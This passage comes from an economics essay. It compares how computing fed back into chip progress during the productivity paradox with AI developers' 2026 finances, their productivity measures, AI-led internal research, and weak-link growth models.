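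Intel needed such help because the number of transistors grew about fourfold with each generation of processors. In *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016), four engineers who worked on the company's design tools describe how Intel adopted university research early. In the 1980s, Intel and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built one of the first industrial logic synthesis systems.

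Synthesis further reduced the need for engineers to work with individual transistors. An engineer uses a language much like a programming language to describe what the circuit should do. One program turns the description into a network of gates, and others position the gates and route the wires. *Limitations and Challenges of Computer-Aided Design Technology for CMOS VLSI*, a 2001 survey by Bryant, Cheng and colleagues, reports that the main elements of this process had not changed since the late 1980s. By 1999 Intel was using more than 100 software tools to design, check and test its processors, as its head of design technology wrote in *Designing for Success* (Spirakis, 1999).

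Engineers used each generation of computers to run the software for designing the next generation of chips, which created a feedback loop. However, design tools mainly helped engineers use the transistors they had. Fitting more transistors on a chip also required advances in manufacturing, which design software alone could not produce.

### Why faster computers did not catch up

The loop was weakest in checking designs. Before making a chip, engineers test its design by simulating it on a computer, and Bryant and colleagues describe companies with "farms" of several hundred computers that ran simulations around the clock. The engineers who wrote the tests and studied the results typically outnumbered the designers. Simulation took up a growing share of both computers and staff, yet it still often delayed chips.

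Suppose a new computer is twice as fast as the old one, and engineers use it to simulate a chip with twice as many transistors. Each step of the simulation takes about twice the work, so the new computer completes about as many steps per day as the old one did with the old chip. But the larger chip needs more steps to test because it has more parts that can interact in unexpected ways. The engineers fall behind unless they buy more computers or find better methods.

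Engineers could never test a chip design on every possible input. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and checking them all at 100 billion per second would take several years. Doubling the length of the numbers squares the number of inputs. Engineers therefore test a sample, and cannot reliably tell when they have tested enough. In 1994 Intel had to recall its Pentium processor, at a cost of $475 million, because of an error that affected fewer than one in a billion divisions.

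Better software helped more than faster hardware alone. Simulators that update the whole circuit once per clock cycle, instead of following every signal change, could run at least ten times as fast. Bryant and colleagues did not expect similar gains in future, because simulators were already highly efficient. They call design technology an amplifier of human effort, but even with it, chip design required a growing amount of that effort.

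### The design productivity gap

In 1997 Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers, warned that designers were falling behind the factories. Manufacturing capability was growing about 40% a year and design capability about 20%. At those rates a company would need nearly five times as many designers after ten years to make full use of the transistors available:

(1.40 ÷ 1.20)¹⁰ ≈ 4.7

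The industry called this shortfall the design productivity gap. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's joint planning document, also reports that manufacturing a chip takes a predictable number of weeks, while designing and checking it takes an unpredictable number of months or years.

*Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) says that the industry never felt the effects of the predicted gap, and looks for the reasons in a survey of how companies check their designs. One likely reason is that designers can reuse working blocks in new chips, so the number of transistors can grow much faster than the amount of new design. The warning also suited companies that sold design software. EE Journal (2013) jokes that every presentation in the business opened with the same slides, showing transistor counts outgrowing what a talented engineer can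 design.

The productivity growth behind the warning was still impressive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* reports that Anirudh Devgan, the head of the design software company Cadence, credits three changes in method with about a tenfold gain each: designing at the level of transistors, building chips from standard cells, and reusing designs. Together they make about a thousandfold gain, equivalent to 20% growth a year for 38 years. Devgan sells such tools and his numbers are round, but they agree reasonably well with Sematech's.

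Bloom and colleagues' estimates already include whatever computers did for chip research. Guzey and colleagues raise this as a problem, noting that a modern chip factory could not exist without computers. They add that Bloom and colleagues considered a case study of gene sequencing but worried about how to count the research behind Moore's law, which had made sequencing cheaper. For chips, though, the help from computers strengthens the finding that progress became harder. If better tools made each researcher three times as productive, for example, progress would have become 54 times as hard without them, instead of 18 times. Computers reduced the number of additional researchers the industry needed, but it still needed more.

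### Computers used to make computers

Computer makers also used computers in their factories and offices. In Issues in Science and Technology, Stiroh and McGuckin attribute nearly 40% of the output growth that the computer-producing sector got from capital services in 1979–91 to computers. (Capital services are the work that buildings and equipment do in a year.)

That is a large share of a small amount, so the feedback was weaker than it sounds. The sector's output grew 2.3% a year and its MFP grew 2.2%, which leaves only about 0.1 percentage points for all inputs together. Labour, energy and materials shrank, so capital must have added somewhat more than 0.1 points. If their decline subtracted 0.4 points a year, capital added 0.5 and computers about 0.2, which is less than a tenth of the sector's growth.

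This calculation treats a computer like any other machine that helps produce this year's output. When an engineer uses a computer to design a better product, the gain counts toward the sector's MFP, so the calculation does not separate out what computers contributed to research. The estimate of 40% therefore gives little information about how much computers sped up their own improvement. It does show that computer makers, like other businesses in those years, gained little from simply owning more computing power.

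### Who paid for the research

The money for the growing research effort had to come from outside the sector, apart from what computer and chip makers earned by selling to each other. Businesses bought computers as equipment, households bought them as consumer goods, and governments and customers abroad bought them too.

Some of these customers influenced what the industry made. Jorgenson recounts that Intel developed its first general-purpose microprocessor for a calculator made by Busicom, a Japanese company. Intel kept the rights and began selling the chip in 1971. He also describes IBM's choice of an Intel processor for its personal computer, launched in 1981, as a major breakthrough for Intel.

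An invented example shows why sales had to grow. An industry sells $10 billion of chips a year and spends a tenth of that on research, which pays for 10,000 researchers at $100,000 each. Four decades later, it needs 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same pace, which costs $18 billion a year at the same wage. If sales are still $10 billion, research costs more than the industry's entire revenue. To keep research at a tenth of revenue, sales must rise to $180 billion.

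The world market for information technology grew nearly twice as fast as world GDP between 1987 and 1994, according to Stiroh and McGuckin, and it outgrew GDP in 21 of the 24 OECD countries. In Oliner and Sichel's accounts, chip makers' output weight tripled between 1974–90 and 1996–99. SemiWiki, an industry website, reports that the cost of design software per transistor has fallen about 30% a year, the same rate as chip makers' revenue per transistor, so chip makers were in effect spending a steady share of their revenue on these tools.

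Factories depended on large sales even more directly. Bryant and colleagues put the cost of a new high-volume plant at $2 billion to $3 billion around 2000. The masks that carry one chip's pattern, with the equipment to test it, cost about $1 million, ten times as much as a decade earlier. If a $2.5 billion plant lasts five years and makes 50 million chips a year, it adds $10 to the cost of each chip, or $100 if it makes only five million a year. Without a mass market, a new generation of chips might have been possible to make but too expensive to sell.

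The boom did reinforce itself through this market. Chip makers cut the price of performance, customers found enough new uses to spend more in total, and the extra revenue paid for the research and factories behind the next price cut. This loop probably mattered more than the one through design tools, but it would have weakened if customers had responded to lower prices by spending less in total. Chip makers' share of the economy also could not keep tripling.

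### Progress with a fixed research budget

Bloom and colleagues' baseline can be used to estimate roughly how transistor counts would have grown if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. Each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before, so with constant effort each would have taken about 14% longer. The first would have taken two years, the second 2.3 years, and the eighth more than five. By 1995 the industry would have completed seven doublings instead of twelve, and its chips would have had about 130 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of about 4,000 times.

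The calculation assumes that twice the effort always brings twice the progress, and that difficulty depends only on how far the technology has come. The 8-fold estimate would give about eight doublings by 1995. With either estimate, chips would have improved very quickly by the standards of other industries, but at a slowing rate. Without growing sales, the industry could have had a boom, but it probably could not have kept up its actual pace for two decades.

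The calculation is also generous in one respect, since a fixed research budget would not have paid for the increasingly expensive factories.

### Steady growth or acceleration

Transistor counts grew at a roughly constant percentage rate, but chip prices fell faster after the product cycle shortened from three years to two in the mid-1990s. If each generation brings the same improvement, the shorter cycle raises the annual rate of progress by 50%.

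Oliner and Sichel's estimate of chip makers' MFP growth rose by more than that, from 22.7% a year in 1991–95 to 45.0% in 1996–99. Shrinking profit margins could explain much of the difference. Aizcorbe found that they accounted for about a quarter of the fall in Intel's prices in 1993–99, and taking a quarter off 45.0% leaves about 34%, which is one and a half times 22.7%. The data are too rough to support so close a match, since her figures cover a single company and slightly different years. Still, the match suggests that the shorter cycle and narrower margins could have produced the faster price declines without any lasting increase in the rate of acceleration.

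Faster progress in the late 1990s would also make little difference to the findings on research productivity. If the true growth rate at the end of the period Bloom and colleagues studied was 50% higher than they assume, research productivity would have fallen 12-fold instead of 18-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues cite their study as evidence that the feedback elasticity in semiconductors was well below 1, too low for progress to speed up unless inputs grew. The price record is consistent with this. Chip makers shortened their product cycle once, while research effort was rising and customers were buying far more computers. The cost of computing later fell more slowly. Progress over the whole period is best described as roughly exponential, with one faster stretch, and the industry sustained it by spending more on research.

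## Measurements of AI developers: how closely AI research fits the computing case

AI developers are still small next to the American economy, as computer makers were, and they too depend on growing research budgets. The important differences are that most of what AI researchers produce never has a price and that AI already does a large part of the research.

The best financial figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, and from press reports on it. OpenAI has not published accounts, but journalists have seen what it told investors. Evidence on how AI is changing AI research comes almost entirely from these two companies, and both have reason to impress investors.

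### Size

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, reports OpenAI's figure for the same quarter. Together the two companies were selling about $108 billion a year. US GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so their output weight is:

$108 billion ÷ $32,000 billion ≈ 0.34%

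Computers and chips had a combined weight of 1.3% in 1974–90, almost four times as much. Nobody has measured AI developers' multifactor productivity (MFP) growth, but multiplying the weight by several possible rates shows how much they could add to the aggregate:

| Assumed MFP growth per year | Contribution to aggregate MFP growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 11.6%, the computer makers' rate in 1974–90 | 0.04 |
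| 30.9%, the chip makers' rate in 1974–90 | 0.10 |
| 59% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.34 |

AI developers' MFP would have to grow about 59% a year to match the 0.2 points that computers and chips contributed together. If it grew at the computer makers' rate, AI developers' contribution would be too small to show up in official figures after rounding.

The weight is approximate. Anthropic counts the full price of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as the Russian technology site iXBT notes in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Sales, marketing and distribution partnerships cost the company 19% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic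 any time soon*. Subtracting the full 19% would lower the combined weight only to 0.30%, and including Google, Meta and other developers would raise it.

Annualized revenue, which companies extrapolate from a short period, is less reliable than quarterly revenue. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

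Revenue is also larger than value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts computing and infrastructure at 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Anthropic buys most of this from others, so its value added is at most about 0.1% of GDP. But sales are the right figure for the output weight, because a developer's productivity gains can also reduce what it buys. If a developer learns to run its model on half as many chips, it saves on purchases, and the economy can use the freed chips for something else.

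The weight is also growing much faster than computing's did. Computers and chips took more than a decade to go from 1.3% to 2.2%. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled. These ratios imply that the two companies' combined weight was about 0.06% in the third quarter of 2025. Their weight averaged about 0.2% over the year, so even a doubling of their MFP would have added only about 0.2 points.

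If combined revenue tripled every year, AI developers would reach a weight of 1.3% in about 15 months. MFP growth of 100% a year would then add 1.3 points to the aggregate, which would be hard to miss. Flat national figures are weak evidence about AI developers in 2026, but they could become fairly strong evidence within two or three years if revenue keeps growing rapidly. It may not. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

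### What the national accounts record

Unlike computers, most of an AI developer's work has no market price. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute (chips, data centres and the power to run them), but only $2.38 billion of this went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

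The US national accounts include research in output and have treated it as investment since 2013. But when a company does research for its own use, there is no sale price, so statisticians value the research mainly by what it cost.

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on research in each of two years and makes twice as many improvements in the second. If its research output is measured at cost, it is $10 billion in both years. Unless the price index for research accounts for the increase in improvements, measured real output does not grow either, and the laboratory seems no more productive. Mainframes had a similar measurement problem before the official price index of 1985.

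Counting research as output adds $5.93 billion to Anthropic's sales of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, which raises its output by 36%. OpenAI spends more on research relative to its sales, so its increase is probably larger. Even if research doubled the two companies' combined output, their weight would be about 0.7%, roughly half of computing's during the paradox.

Research progress can still appear in the statistics later, when the company sells a better model, but only if statisticians adjust the model's price for quality.

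AI also differs from computers in how it enters GDP. When a bank bought a computer, statisticians recorded an investment, which is part of final output, but when it pays for AI by usage, they normally record an intermediate input, like electricity. This makes AI similar to the chips inside a computer, so errors in its official price will cancel out in the national total, except on sales to households or customers abroad.

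So the total could be about right while the industry figures showed no boom among AI developers. How companies are classified could add to the problem. Anthropic's filing lists the securities regulator's industry code 7372, which covers packaged software. Statistical agencies use a different system, but if they also group AI developers with other software companies, they will publish one figure for both, much as they did for computers and other industrial machinery in the 1980s.

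### Speed

AI models are improving very fast by most available measures, but these measures don't share a unit with those used for computers. One of the most widely cited comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long a skilled person needs for various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

In its essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic reports that this length was about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. It estimates that the length now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At that rate, the length grows eightfold each year, while the number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years.

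Doubling the number of transistors on a processor has a fairly clear physical meaning. But a model that can do a 12-hour task isn't 180 times as useful as one that can do a four-minute task, and it fails in half its attempts at 12-hour tasks. The trend in task length looks similar at 80% reliability, which makes the growth rate more believable, but it still doesn't measure output.

AI tests also have ceilings, unlike the count of computations per second that Nordhaus used. METR had too few long tasks to measure the limit of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, and could report only that it managed tasks of at least 16 hours. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to close to the maximum within fifteen months. Once scores are that high, a test can't show whether progress is continuing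 at the same speed.

The closest equivalent to a quality-adjusted computer price is the price of getting an AI model to do a fixed task. Developers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text, code or image, and the price per token can change quite differently from the price per task. In a hypothetical example, a model priced at $10 per million tokens needs 200,000 tokens for a job, so the job costs $2. Its successor is priced at $8 per million, 20% less. If the new model needs only 150,000 tokens, the job costs $1.20, which is 40% less. If it needs 400,000 because it works through the problem at greater length, the job costs $3.20, which is 60% more.

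Price per task is a better measure than price per token for comparison with computers, because customers want completed tasks. The comparison has to hold the task fixed, because customers' average bill can rise as they move to longer tasks, even while any given task gets cheaper.

Anthropic estimates that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and that typical workloads cost about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. The Opus reduction, from one model to the next, is about as large as the yearly fall in memory chip prices between 1974 and 1996.

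Prices may understate the developers' progress. Intel's margins shrank in the 1990s, so its prices fell faster than its productivity rose. Anthropic's margins grew. After the cost of serving customers, it kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. If Anthropic had charged the same price for the same work in both periods, the cost of serving each dollar's worth of that work would have fallen from 88 cents to 15 cents, about a sixth of what it was.

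Not all of that is a productivity gain. Demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, so the company may have been able to charge more. Better or cheaper chips would also lower its costs, but chip makers would deserve the credit for that progress. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the cost of shared computers among serving, training and research. The one-sixth figure is therefore evidence that costs fell quickly, but it has a large margin of error.

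Anthropic's revenue per employee also rose, from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year. Labour productivity in computer manufacturing grew 25.1% a year during the paradox. But each Anthropic employee also had much more computing power, and revenue reflects demand as well as output. The improvement is extremely fast by the standards of other industries, but nobody can yet calculate an MFP growth rate for AI developers that can be compared with Oliner and Sichel's for computers.

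### Feedback: AI in AI research

When Intel's engineers let software arrange parts of the 386 processor, they still decided what the chip should do and checked the result. AI developers now delegate a much wider range of work. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Financial Express puts the figure for September at more than 90% of contributions.

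In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

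Anthropic repeats a more controlled test with every new model. Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing all the original checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task stays the same, so the results can be compared across models, but their size depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against treating them as speed-ups of real training.

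Claude has also run an AI safety research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the work by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

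Choosing what to do next remains harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, gave Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. The first set shows improvement between models, but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had made mistakes.

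In September 2026, Anthropic tried to summarise all this in one number. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

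Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It also reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts Claude's share at 1% in March, so nearly all of the increase came between March and August.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's product was rating its own role.

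Even if the ratings are right, a rise from 1% to 26% does not necessarily mean that AI's contribution grew 26-fold. Many tasks may have been near the top of AL3, so that a moderate improvement moved them to AL4. The index also measures who does the work, which is weak evidence of how much sooner the work gets done.

OpenAI has made similar claims. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

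These figures describe how much researchers use AI. Three agent-days are not equivalent to three extra researchers, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also treats the number as a measure of the work people delegate. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI agents.

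OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures, and Anthropic's experience suggests why. As Claude produced more code, checking it became a bottleneck. Suppose a change takes eight days to write and two days to review. If AI writes it eight times as fast, the total falls from ten days to three, a little more than three times as fast. If the review also takes four days instead of two because the code is unfamiliar, the work is only twice as fast as before. Chip designers had a similar problem when software let them create larger designs than they could test.

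The feedback loop in AI research covers more of the work than design software did in computing in the 1980s, and it has expanded quickly. But the companies' figures mostly measure tasks, code and hours. None is an estimate of the feedback elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when AI gets 1% better. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would at least let them check the figures.

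### Inputs

AI developers have increased their research inputs much faster than chip makers did. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later, nearly five times as much. Research effort in the chip industry grew a little more than fourfold during the entire productivity paradox, if it grew at the average rate Bloom and colleagues found for 1971–2014.

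Their formula, in which growth equals research productivity times research effort, gives a rough idea of what this implies. If task length now doubles every four months instead of every seven, the pace of progress has risen by 75%. Set against a fivefold increase in spending, this gives:

1.75 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 0.36

A dollar of research spending would then produce about a third as much progress as before. This estimate combines an industry-wide pace of progress with one company's spending over one year. Some of that spending paid for larger training runs and everyday internal use, which Bloom and colleagues would not count as research. The result is therefore only an illustration, but it shows that fast progress and widespread use of AI in research can occur even as each improvement becomes more expensive, as in the chip industry.

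As with the estimates for chips, the calculation already includes any effect AI tools had on the researchers' work, so it can't show how large that effect was.

Both companies describe computing power as a limit on their research. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable class of models, for security reasons. The next week, the computing power allocated to Astra experiments fell 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting to run.

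If so, adding automated researchers will speed up progress only to the extent that they use the available chips better or the company obtains more chips. Anthropic expects that even if AI could develop its successors without human help, the pace would depend on computing power and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods.

Anthropic is buying as much capacity as it can. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports spending commitments of about $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The $70.7 billion is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Some of these agreements are conditional, so the company may spend less.

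AI developers also face different chip prices than computer makers did. Computer makers bought chips that became much cheaper every year. AI developers benefit from better chips too, but computing capacity is so scarce that Anthropic is paying higher prices for some of it, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use Nvidia chips. Such shortages could slow AI research even if the models became better at doing it.

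### Customers

Chip makers could afford more research because businesses and households kept buying more computers. AI developers' revenue now covers most of their costs, though the two largest independent companies are in very different positions:

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $3.30 billion | 35% |
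| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $17.53 billion | 97% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $20.9 billion | 48% |
| Both, third quarter of 2026 | $26.96 billion | $38.4 billion | 70% |

These costs are revenue plus the reported operating loss. OpenAI's loss matches its adjusted margin of −109%, which probably leaves out some expenses, so its true share may be lower. Anthropic also reported much larger net losses, including $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, not research spending.

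Investors covered the remaining 30% and have also provided a large reserve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. He describes AI that builds its successors as the company's core business plan. A developer with that much money could expand research for some time without growing sales, which computer makers in the 1980s could hardly have done on the same scale. But it could not meet commitments of $900 billion from that reserve.

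Some of the money also circulates among technology companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. AMD, Broadcom, Google and others planned to invest another $26 billion in the share sale. When a supplier invests in its customer, part of the customer's spending is the supplier's money, so a rise in orders doesn't necessarily mean the wider economy values AI more.

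Revenue from customers is better evidence of outside demand. Nearly 12,000 organisations spent at least $100,000 each with Anthropic over a year, mostly on writing software and office work. But some of this revenue came from other technology companies, including billions of dollars from Meta and Microsoft. More recently, such customers have urged their staff to use in-house tools, and other companies have begun to limit what their engineers spend on AI. The published figures don't show how much of the revenue comes from outside the technology industry.

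What customers pay for AI also doesn't show how much their productivity has risen. AI that costs as much as the programmers' time it replaces raises labour productivity but not MFP, as with computers that replaced clerks. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis searched earnings calls and found that executives mostly described gains they still expected. That fits the computing case, in which heavy purchases came well before most of the measured gains, though the gains expected from AI may not arrive.

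If AI developers' customers become more productive, they could raise national productivity far more than the developers' own MFP growth would. If the rest of the economy became 0.5% more productive, that would add about 0.5 points, which is more than AI developers would add at their current weight if they doubled their MFP in a year. A rise in national productivity would therefore be poor evidence of a boom in AI research.

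Of the six comparisons, feedback is the clearest misfit:

| Point of comparison | Computing during the paradox | AI developers in 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Combined output weight of 1.3% in 1974–90 | About 0.34%, but growing much faster | Fits for now |
| Visibility | Makers sold machines with market prices; official indexes caught up in 1985 | Models have prices, but research for internal use enters the accounts mainly at cost | Partial fit |
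| Speed | Quality-adjusted prices fell rapidly for decades | Rapid gains on tests and falling costs per task, with no accepted measure of output | Partial fit |
| Feedback | Software automated parts of chip design | AI writes most of Anthropic's code and leads 26% of its research work, by the company's own estimates | Misfit; effect on the pace of progress unknown |
| Inputs | Research effort grew about fourfold in two decades | Anthropic's research compute spending grew nearly fivefold in a year | Fits, with much faster growth |
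| Customers | Sales paid for research and factories | Sales cover about 70% of the two companies' costs, and investors cover the rest | Partial fit |

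## Growth models: what fast progress in one sector does to the whole

AI developers' figures can't show how far a boom among them would spread. Economists study this with growth models, which trace how faster progress would affect the rest of the economy under stated assumptions. Two models are most relevant to the computing precedent. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask what the economy gains when machines become far better at some of its tasks, and conclude that growth would speed up only slowly. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI research could keep speeding up without more researchers or chips.

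### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford's business school treat production as a set of tasks that a business can't skip. A phone maker has to design, build and market its phones and look after customers, and a brilliant design is worth little if the factory fails. The necessary tasks that improve slowly are the weak links. Michael Kremer built an economic model on this idea in 1993, inspired partly by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger after a rubber seal failed.

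How much weak links hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, a business needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of a single task would make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates the idea with software, which makes up about 2% of GDP. He calculates that unlimited software would make the country only 2% richer. This result assumes an elasticity of one half, at which the formula is simple:

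1 ÷ output = 0.02 ÷ software + 0.98 ÷ everything else

All three quantities start at 1. They then change as follows:

| Change | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Software doubles | 1.0% |
| Software grows tenfold | 1.8% |
| Software becomes unlimited | 2.0% |
| Everything else grows by 10% | 9.8% |

The first doubling of software provides half of all the output that more software could ever add. After that, the economy has plenty of software, and shortages of everything else limit further gains.

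The general formula, in which s is the task's share of GDP and σ is the elasticity of substitution, is:

Output after the change ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti also apply it to cognitive work. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for work that AI could do at a computer. The gain depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
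|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The journal version of Jones's essay also puts the gain at 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor. But in that version, cognitive work makes up half of all inputs, which would give 35% at an elasticity of 0.3. Jones has probably lowered the elasticity to 0.2, which gives 19%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post, reports an elasticity of 0.2 from a later draft of Jones's paper with Tonetti.

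These gains look small next to the word "unlimited", but some would show up in national statistics. A 19% gain spread over 20 years adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, nearly as much as the whole speed-up in labour productivity after 1995. The software example is much closer to the productivity paradox, because a 2% gain spread over ten years adds 0.2 points a year, the same as computer and chip makers contributed in 1974–90.

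The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good, though indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of earlier research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, since a company can replace labour with capital by giving more tasks to machines, even if no task can replace another.

Computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though computing power has multiplied. If computing could easily replace other inputs, cheaper computing should have raised that share. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, when prices were falling fastest. In the model, this happens when companies hand new tasks to computers quickly enough to outweigh the falling price of the tasks computers already do.

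### What automation did for computer makers

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a company automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The gain comes only as the machine keeps improving after the switch, because the two cost the same when the switch happens. Suppose a clerk and a machine each process a batch of forms for $20, and the machine improves 3.6% a year faster than the clerk. After ten years, the machine does the batch for about $14, while the clerk would still charge $20.

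Growth in multifactor productivity (MFP) therefore has two parts:

MFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. Jones and Tonetti's estimates are:

Private business, 1950–2023: −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% ≈ 1.2%

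Computers and electronics, 1987–2017: 9.0% + 0.41 × 9.5% ≈ 12.9%

The official figure for computers and electronics is 12.8%. Machines' lead accounts for all MFP growth in private business but less than a third of the growth among computer makers. These are bounds, because the method gives the highest possible baseline and the lowest possible lead.

Jones and Tonetti then estimate how much MFP growth each industry would have lost if it had automated no more tasks after 1987. Computer makers would have lost at least 20%, compared with 50% in retail and software and 57% in car making. So automation contributed to the computer makers' boom but mattered less there than elsewhere. Most of the years in the estimate came after the paradox, and the computer industry in their data includes other electronics.

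The weakest part of the accounting is the automation rate, the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list tasks in each industry and estimate how many were automated in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate were half their estimate, the machines' lead would fall from 3.6% to 0.1% a year in private business and from 9.5% to 2.0% in computers. These figures are minimums, so the true lead could still be large, but the accounts would no longer show that it is.

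### Two simulations

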